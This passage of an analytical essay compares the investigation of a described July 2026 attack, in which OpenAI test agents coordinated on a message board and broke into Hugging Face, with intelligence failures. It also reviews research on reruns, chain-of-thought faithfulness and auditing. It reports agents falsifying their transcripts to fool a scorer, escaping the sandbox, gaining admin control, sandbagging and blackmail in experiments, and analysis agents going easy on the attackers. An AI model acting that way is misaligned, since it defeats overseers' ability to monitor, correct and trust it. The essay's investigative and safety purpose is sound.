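| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | No confident conclusions; the full record of the message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Main types of message identified; signs that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Chronology of the agents' joint projects; discovery that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts |

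Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged 3 million tokens, an assumed figure, the 1,300 transcripts would contain 3.9 billion tokens, or about 2.9 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 195,000 hours to read them, about a century at 2,000 working hours a year. If the three investigators had read for eight hours a day on all six days, together they would not have finished one transcript of average length.

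They used analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, for most of the reading. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to process the whole collection once in about ten minutes. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit, or about $300 per transcript. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators needed several visits to establish some of the basic facts. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the investigators took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for the agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Similarly, CIA analysts in 2001 were studying "Mukhtar" without knowing that he was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed.

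The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so they didn't directly show which agent had done something first. The investigators estimated the times from clock readings that agents happened to see. When they hid known times and estimated them again, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test drew more heavily on stretches with many clock readings, so the order of events is less certain where readings were sparse.

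### How much of the attack the transcripts covered

OpenAI found the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the weaknesses the agents had exploited. Like the keyword searches in the Ariane study, this could miss anything the searchers did not already know to look for. For the third visit, OpenAI used a broader rule. It collected 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, from every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July in which the search found a reference to the main message board.

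The investigators could not check either set by sampling the transcripts left out, because they did not have those transcripts. They did have a nearly complete copy of the message board, and every message had an author. They could estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered by picking messages at random and checking what share had authors who appeared in the transcripts.

On the second visit they drew 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Their analysis agent traced only three of the 15 to their authors. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then took about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the set chosen by keyword covered roughly 30 percent of the attack. The first search missed half of the authors that the more thorough one found, so a poor search can make a collection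 look less complete than it is.

On the third visit the investigators drew another 100 messages and told the analysis agent to try again, with different methods, whenever it failed.

| Result for each message | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that posted it | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found nothing | 1 |

Most of the six partial results came from transcripts that stopped early or were missing a stretch of activity. In its transcript, one agent reasoned about messages under its own name that it could not remember sending.

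Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because even if agents missing from the collection had written 5.4 percent of the messages, a sample of 100 would include at most one of those messages about one time in forty. Because many transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimated that they had records of a little over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board.

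Tracing tests coverage only for agents that posted messages. It cannot reveal agents that read the board without posting, or what agents told one another elsewhere. The investigators found that agents had also used other channels, including outside services. Scans suggested that these carried a small minority of the traffic, but the investigators had not studied them closely. Within these limits, tracing is the most useful part of the inquiry for anyone investigating agents. It measured coverage, which investigators usually have to guess, and the result led OpenAI to hand over a much fuller set of transcripts.

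### Falsified transcripts

The agents feared the scorer and expected it to read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to change what the transcripts showed. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the collection, in which an agent had made the record of an action or its result differ from what had happened.

All the falsified passages Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot. In one, an agent ran a simple command and its transcript showed a test word instead of the real output. A careful falsification would be harder to see, and they could not rule out that they had missed some. They argued that agents would have needed many intermediate steps to get from these experiments to a large, invisible forgery, and that some of those steps should have shown up. But they had not thoroughly searched the message board for signs of a successful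 forgery.

The falsifications also show how a scanner can fail without anyone noticing. An early scan for deception missed them. The investigators found them in follow-up work on the third visit and then wrote a scanner to detect them, which produced the count of 96. Even this scanner missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher.

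In its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, unless its monitors read a separate copy that the agents could not change. Neither report explains the discrepancy, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. The discrepancy matters for future incidents because OpenAI plans to rely more heavily on such monitors.

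Investigators can also check one set of records against another. When an agent altered its own transcript, its messages usually remained on the board, where other agents discussed and copied the technique. But the board could have been altered too, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought this unlikely because they had seen several agents try to change messages and none succeed, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

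### A thousand pages from the analysis agents

The investigators ran twelve scans over the full collection. For each, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections and listed passages where an agent showed a given behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents to its own detriment. It explained each passage and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, went back to a few of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these write-ups and inspected some of the passages themselves.

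Together the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, many of them hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The agents had spared the investigators the century of reading, but their reports created a smaller overload. The investigators did not have time to make much use of three of the twelve scans, which covered large joint projects, teamwork and evading security checks. They tried to check the agents' work, but a single message or line of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of context, so they had to take much of the work on trust.

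The investigators took a while to notice some of the errors they caught. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look through everything for interesting behaviour, it found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its other claims did not hold up. They thought a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, and they expected that other errors remained.

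The analysis agents also tended to take the side of the agents they were describing. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it was even more lenient. It suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved it.

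About 5 percent of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was describing events it had taken part in. The rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. The investigators saw no case in which Sol lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed one. They worried that reading so many transcripts of agents helping one another might encourage Sol to do the same.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of messages on the board and the share that investigators could trace come from steps that others can repeat, and OpenAI repeated one of them. Findings about what the agents wanted depend much more on Sol's reading. For example, one scan indicated that at least 20 percent of agents were clearly interested in altering their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser definitions were around 50 percent.

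Findings that something rarely happened are the least secure. A scan for agents that considered warning a human produced ten hits, of which between three and six were real, and none of those agents acted on the idea. The investigators could judge the false alarms by reading the ten passages, but they had no comparable check for cases the scan had missed, and they already knew that the scan for falsified records had missed some. The same caution applies to their conclusion that agents seldom tried to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks.

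Wijk and colleagues described most of these problems themselves and wrote that the inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

### Hugging Face's and OpenAI's own accounts

Hugging Face was the first to reconstruct the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts raised the alarm. Staff then used analysis agents to examine a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, and within hours they had a timeline and a list of the stolen credentials, which would normally take days.

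Commercial AI models refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. METR's investigators ran into the same kind of filter, and OpenAI turned it off for them. Hugging Face's solution had the advantage of using a model that had played no part in the attack and did not depend on the company whose agents were under investigation.

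Hugging Face's log showed what the attacker had done, but not who it was or why it attacked. On 16 July the company reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion, and said it did not know which model had powered the system. It also said that its analysis had separated real damage from decoys. The METR investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, found little sign of attempts to mislead people, so some of the supposed decoys may have been failed attack attempts.

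OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but did not know that they had carried out an attack. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and on 20 July it warned Hugging Face about credentials it had found in files the agents had stored on another company's service. It learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them, which Willison (2026) picked out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had been investigating the same incident, and OpenAI's systems appeared in its evidence.

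OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period than METR's, from the first messages between agents in May to the takeover of some of OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July. OpenAI also had its models review the reasoning in millions of past runs. It found that the research model behind most of the attack had sometimes earned rewards in training for exploiting its surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common during training. METR's investigators could not have found this because they had no access to training records.

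The two reports explain the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI described agents looking for solutions to their puzzles, and noted that 93 percent of the puzzles they discussed on the board came from the 22 percent that no OpenAI model had ever solved. METR's investigators thought that stealing answers was a minor motive by the time of the attack, because the agents already had them. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came closer to METR's view, acknowledging that many agents kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer. The explanations are compatible if the impossible puzzles drove agents to the board and worry about the scorer drove them on to Hugging Face.

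The review *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticized OpenAI's technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR's report partly fills both gaps. It quotes the agents at length and says their instructions told them to use only the intended weakness in each puzzle and warned that any other approach would fail.

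### The dispute over access

Critics of the METR inquiry objected mainly to the limits OpenAI had set. The investigators could not examine the message boards that agents had used in May and June, or the events of 19 July. They also could not ask how the behaviour had arisen, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or what the agents would have done in other circumstances. The question of a wider pattern was pressing because Anthropic and Meta had both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

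The inquiry fell well short of METR's own previously published list of what such an inquiry needs, which The Decoder summarised in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
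| Complete transcripts | Most of the activity from 7 to 13 July, and one transcript from 26 June |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Scans of training data for similar incidents | None |

OpenAI said it had locked away the research model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it kept outsiders from testing whether the agents would behave the same way again.

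Critics also questioned whether the report was independent. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, let them publish only 30 word for word. The investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill for data, computing credit and any future invitation, and they used its model to read the records.

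Wijk and colleagues answered some of this in the report. They took no payment apart from the credit, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the text said so. They also disclosed that their awareness that a harsh inquiry might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their claims about the questions they had been allowed to ask, and praised OpenAI for answering them and sharing more data.

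Their answer holds up well for the week they studied. OpenAI's own check showed that the first transcripts covered less than a third of the attack, and OpenAI then supplied most of the rest. A company trying to hide the attack would have had little reason to do that. But their answer does not resolve the objection to the dates. The investigators had no large sample of messages to trace for May and June and could not test OpenAI's account of those weeks. The one earlier transcript they received, from 26 June, already showed agents using a message board.

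### What OpenAI saw before July

The events outside METR's dates are most relevant to whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack. OpenAI reported several occasions when its staff or monitoring tools had detected part of what was happening.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
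| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity; staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared internal system, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff investigated, and the next day linked the agents to Hugging Face |

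Agents had set up a new message board by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* was blunter, treating the May sighting as proof that OpenAI had known for weeks that its models could get out.

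Someone looked at the evidence in each of the three sightings before the attack, so data overload does not explain why the sightings failed to stop it. On 27 June staff had identified the message board and the evaluation behind it. But on 5 July the leaders of the response did not understand that the agents had been working together. They treated the incident as a break-in to one system, closed the route the agents had used, and let the same kind of test start again. In 2000 a CIA station had likewise remarked on Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles in a cable that prompted no action.

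Hindsight bias makes these signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff investigated that spring and found harmless, and nobody had seen hundreds of agents attack another company before. Criticism of the decision to resume on 7 July relies less on hindsight, because by then OpenAI knew that someone had gained administrator control of an internal system during a hacking test, and some of its staff knew that agents were messaging one another.

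Volume did matter in another way. While the attack was developing, the agents wrote openly about it in their chains of thought, but nobody was reading them. One agent reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", on finding the others. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of some of its models, but mostly when employees used them for coding, and seldom in research runs like these.

OpenAI has since extended this monitoring, and says that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents' openness makes that plausible. But OpenAI had tuned the monitors it used in its investigation to the behaviour it found there, so testing them on the same incident probably overstates how well they work. Such a test also doesn't measure false alarms on ordinary runs. An alert would have helped only if the person who received it had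 stopped the test, which the on-call staff decided not to do on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. How long they keep to that will depend partly on how often alerts turn out to be false, which OpenAI has not published.

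## How agent records differ from intelligence files

The people who reconstructed the July 2026 attack had sources that intelligence analysts lack. The attacking agents were running in OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI had stored most of what they did along with the reasoning they wrote. With the right records, a company can also restart an agent from an earlier point, change something and see whether it acts the same way. How far the intelligence precedent applies depends on how useful these advantages are in practice.

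### What the operator can log

Intelligence agencies collect what their targets fail to hide. In January 2000, for example, the CIA had a photocopy of Khalid al-Mihdhar's passport and some surveillance photographs of him. A company that runs AI agents can record every command, result and message, which largely removes the kind of collection failure that David Kahn blamed for the surprise at Pearl Harbor.

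The company still has to decide beforehand what to keep. The July transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. Agents ran their commands in containers, sealed-off workspaces that sometimes reset. According to Wijk and colleagues, a reset wiped recent activity from the agent's transcript and memory, which probably explains why one agent found messages under its own name that it could not remember sending. Some agents also falsified parts of their transcripts.

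A log can also contain the evidence without anyone recognising it. The agents' message board was in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. OpenAI's copy held about 20 million files and folders, and about 1.2 million of these belonged to the agents' messages and shared files. Only the agents' habit of starting each entry with "zz" marked them as a conversation.

Full logging therefore makes an investigator's work easier, but it moves the difficulty from collecting evidence to finding it.

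### Restarting an agent

A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, choosing each partly at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. An investigator who has saved the text up to some point, and the files the agent was using, can rerun the agent from that point as often as she likes. If the agent cheats in 30 of 100 reruns that start just before a certain sentence, and in 80 of 100 that start just after it, that sentence made cheating more likely.

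*Thought Anchors* (2025) used this method on problems with known answers, rerunning the model 100 times from each sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation.

An investigator can also change the situation an agent faces. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, gave DeepSeek R1 an easy maths test. The files included a note supposedly written by an earlier copy of R1 that had swapped hard questions for easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. The researchers then asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and counted "no" as deception.

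| What the researchers did | Share of runs in which R1 said "no" |
|---|---|
| Left the note as it was | 46.9% |
| Changed its author to a whistleblowing employee | 7.4% |
| Kept the note, but replaced sentences about the earlier copy in R1's reasoning | 33.0% |
| Kept the author, but said the tampering was for fun | About 1% (1 of 86) |

The last row shows that R1 understood the note was something to report. The second row shows how much it mattered who wrote the note. R1 often wrote in its reasoning that the two copies were the same model and ought to be consistent, which may explain why. It expressed doubt about the note at similar rates whoever had written it (12 and 17 percent), so greater trust in its own note probably doesn't explain the effect.

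Reruns can also show that a motive stated in a model's transcript had little effect on what the model did. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied four models in an invented scenario where a model can blackmail someone by threatening to expose an affair. The models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." The researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning from each model that had ended in blackmail, and reran the model 100 times from each sentence. A model often repeats a deleted idea a few lines later, so they kept replacing it until it no longer came back. Statements about survival disappeared after one to four replacements, and removing them barely changed the outcome, while sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

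An investigator can test whether an agent's reasoning influenced its behavior by replacing part of that reasoning, but the replacement text has to come from the model. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences they had written themselves, the rate of blackmail hardly changed, whereas replacements the model generated cut it to zero in some cases. An investigator who edited the reasoning by hand could wrongly conclude that it had no influence.

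Investigators can rerun an AI agent with one detail of its record changed, but the 9/11 Commission could not replay March 2000 a hundred times without the words "Action Required: None" on the cable and count how often someone put Hazmi on the watchlist. Rerunning an agent also offers some protection against hindsight bias, because it shows how often the same situation would have ended differently.

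Changing one thing at a time can still mislead an investigator. Aditya and Gerson had the model Kimi K2.5 improve a funding pitch for a company whose technology helped to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the investors in 65 percent of runs. Changing the location to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59 percent. But after the researchers removed several other reasons to warn investors, the same change cut the rate from 19 to 3 percent. The stronger reasons had hidden the effect of the country.

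### When nobody can rerun the model

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists the minimum that a replay needs: the saved message history and copies of the files as they stood at the time. These may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, although another language model could imitate the services' replies. The July attack would be very hard to replay in full, because the agents were working on Hugging Face's real servers and responding to hundreds of other agents. An investigator could freeze the messages and restart a single agent, but a restarted group would soon act differently from the original.

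On 28 July METR published its own proposals for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed.

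Because OpenAI had locked away the research model that ran most of the agents in the attack, Wijk and colleagues could not measure how often it would attack again from the same starting point. They also could not test whether it would have stopped if its instructions had made clear that no scorer would read the transcripts. Their belief that the agents attacked because of the scorer rests on the agents' own reasoning, without reruns to confirm it.

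GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents, was available, but one model's behavior is a poor guide to another's. In Aditya and Gerson's number-guessing game, a model could cheat by opening the file that held the answer. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8 percent of runs, and the more capable Kimi K2.5 in 6 percent. R1 was also unusual in how much its deception depended on the note coming from its earlier copy. Changing the note's author cut R1's deception sixfold, but cut other models' deception by half at most.

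Being able to rerun the model is probably the greatest advantage that investigators of agents have over intelligence analysts. If the company withdraws the model, investigators can only read the records.

### Asking the agent

Prisoners under interrogation forget, lie and tire, whereas an investigator can put the same question to a hundred fresh copies of an agent, each given the whole transcript. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. After Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated at the guessing game, Aditya and Gerson asked it whether reading the file was legitimate, and it answered yes about 80 percent of the time. When they asked in the third person, it never answered yes. An investigator who asked only about the model's own conduct would have concluded that it had misunderstood the rules.

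The funding pitch gave a similar result. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify each edit, it mentioned protecting investors in every run where it warned them. It mentioned the law in 97 percent of those runs and ethics in 84 percent. But removing the ethical problem from the files cut the warning rate from 65 to 35 percent, far more than any other single change. The model's answers matched this evidence only when it had to rank its motives, and it then ranked human rights first.

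Researchers disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence as mixed. In a 2025 experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In another experiment, a model's judgments about which sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgments did.

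*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives plausible reasons to doubt models' explanations of their own behaviour. A model has no access to the processes that generate its output, and asking it for an explanation can change the decision it is explaining. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, argues that these explanations help to predict what models will do. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that, during training, models learn a behaviour much earlier than they learn to report it accurately, so a model may pick up a bad habit before it can describe it. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) is more encouraging, with evidence that when models are trained to explain themselves, their explanations can track changes in behaviour that the training examples did not cover.

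A model's description of itself can sometimes show that something has gone wrong with it. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful* describes versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers trained on wrong answers or insecure code until they misbehaved more widely. These versions rated themselves as more harmful, and further training on good examples reversed the increase. The ratings correlated closely with the harmfulness of the models' output (0.79 to 0.90). The researchers could not tell whether the models were examining themselves or had just acquired a bad character that describes itself as bad.

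None of those models had a reason to hide anything. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. The models do not confess when asked directly, so an admission is a useful lead but a denial is very weak evidence. Human witnesses have a milder version of the problem, since the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that people confidently give reasons for their choices that were not the causes.

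### What written reasoning leaves out

Intelligence services seldom see an adversary's thoughts. Israel came close when it obtained Hamas's attack plan, but its officers doubted that Hamas intended to carry it out. An agent's chain of thought is far more detailed, and METR's investigators learned from the agents' reasoning why they had attacked.

Reasoning can nevertheless omit the cause of an action even when every sentence in it looks sensible. Macar and colleagues gave a small version of DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, some with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a piece of reasoning that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint and gave the model each question again with the start of that reasoning, adding one sentence at a time and running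 each length 100 times. The model chose the professor's answer more often as it received more of the reasoning, and the rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait", the usual sign that it is reconsidering, 30 percent less often when it had seen a hint.

A reviewer looking for a lie in such a transcript would not find one. The hint had biased many small choices about what to recall and when to stop checking, much as the assumption that Iraq had banned weapons affected how American analysts read one ambiguous report after another.

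Training could make the omissions worse. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR's report on the attack, argued that if a company penalises signs of cheating in a model's reasoning but still rewards the model for finishing the task, the model does best by cheating without writing about it.

The agents in July tried hard to disguise their actions but, according to Wijk and colleagues, seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning. If so, an investigator needs to know how a model was trained before deciding how far to trust its chain of thought. METR's investigators, however, had no access to the training data.

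*Model Incrimination* (2026) sensibly suggests that investigators read an agent's written reasoning to form hypotheses about its motive, then test them by changing its environment. Since nobody has a true record of a model's motives to check the results against, the paper relies on several independent methods reaching the same answer. Written reasoning does not prove an explanation, but it makes the right one much easier to think of, which was also an aim of Heuer's techniques.

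### Planting known cases

An overseer can mix agent transcripts with known faults into the ones reviewers read and count how many of the faulty ones they catch. An intelligence agency would find this test awkward, because someone might act on an invented plot and the agency has few real plots to model it on.

Planting faulty transcripts would help measure recall. The overseer with 10,000 transcripts had to read 200 unflagged ones to estimate that her scanner found 55 percent of the faults, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 26 to 91 percent. If she planted 40 faulty transcripts and the scanner caught 22, she would get the same estimate with a range of roughly 40 to 70 percent, without any extra reading.

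Researchers have published tests of this kind for AI reviewers. Sanayei and colleagues built faulty runs as planted cases to test Sauron. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a harder exercise, in which the reviewer has to judge intent. In one version, a model has secret instructions to send money to an account whose address differs from a friend's by one letter. In the other, a model pays the friend as asked, and the researchers then change that letter throughout its record. A good investigation should find the first model guilty and the second innocent.

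Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in models rather than in transcripts, so their collection tests auditors who can talk to a model. The same models could be used to generate transcripts for reviewers. In August, METR's investigators ran a related test, comparing their estimates of clock times with known ones.

All these tests cover only the kinds of cases that the people planting them have thought of. The first scan for deception in the July transcripts missed the falsified passages, and a planted test would have exposed that gap only if someone had already thought that agents might falsify their own records. Thomas Schelling's "poverty of expectations" applies to the people who write the tests as well as those who take them. Planting still lets investigators measure how often they miss the kinds of cases they plant, whereas an intelligence agency has hardly any way to learn its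 own miss rate.

### Hours instead of months

The CIA had a copy of Mihdhar's passport for twenty months before the September 11 attacks, and nearly eleven months passed between Nidal Hasan's first message to Anwar al-Aulaqi and the Fort Hood shootings. The agents moved much faster. They posted their first message on the main board on the evening of 8 July. One of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July and an exploitable flaw early the next day. By that afternoon, less than three days after the first message, another agent was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or one every twelve seconds.

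Investigation moved far more slowly. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. METR's investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, sixteen days after the attack ended. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Speed makes this part of the task harder than it was for the intelligence agencies. Reconstruction can't stop an attack that lasts three days, so prevention depends on automatic alerts and on someone who acts on them. However, the operator can stop every agent at once, a power no government had over al-Qaeda. Reconstruction is most useful between runs. OpenAI's staff had traced agents to a message board on 27 June, and a careful look at its contents could have informed the decision to restart the tests on 7 July.

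### Is the analogy too loose?

Critics can fairly object that most agent records describe routine work with no adversary. When researchers look closely at alarming behaviour, they often find a mundane cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten such cases. In one, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 making up search results and concluded that the model had mistaken the real results for an attempt to manipulate it. It had been trained to ignore such attempts. In another, R1 deliberately failed an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. R1's reasoning showed confusion about whether it was supposed to fail, though its behaviour looked like self-preservation. In Aditya and Gerson's version of the test, clearer wording cut the rate of deliberate failure from 60.5 to 4.2 percent.

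Flaws in a test sometimes cause an agent's failures. Transluce found that an agent built on GPT-4o was failing some hacking tasks because software packages were missing, and adding them raised its success rate from 68.6 to 78 percent. Real incidents are rarer. TechFeed reported that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. The main cause was a test environment mistakenly left connected to the internet.

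The post's ten benign cases were chosen as examples of alarming behaviour that turned out to be harmless, so they do not show how often that happens. But the objection is right that a reviewer of agent records will mostly be looking at accidents.

The lack of deception in routine agent transcripts is a weaker objection to the comparison itself, because many of the intelligence failures involved no deception of the analyst either. Nobody was hiding the cause of the Ariane 5 accident from the ten analysts who studied it. Mihdhar and Hazmi rented a flat in San Diego under their own names, and Hasan's email address appeared in all eighteen messages. Officials missed Abdulmutallab's visa because one of them had misspelled his name. An office that reviews routine transcripts can also have searches that miss records without warning, labels that lead people not to act, and cases that nobody owns.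 The comparison is weakest for 7 October 2023, when Hamas was trying to mislead the people watching it.

That case is still relevant to reviewing routine records, because Israeli officers had a harmless explanation for each warning sign, and similar explanations had been right before. A reviewer who has seen ten alarming transcripts turn out to be the result of confusion has good reason to expect the same of the eleventh. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that this reasonable scepticism will make a genuine case especially hard to prove.
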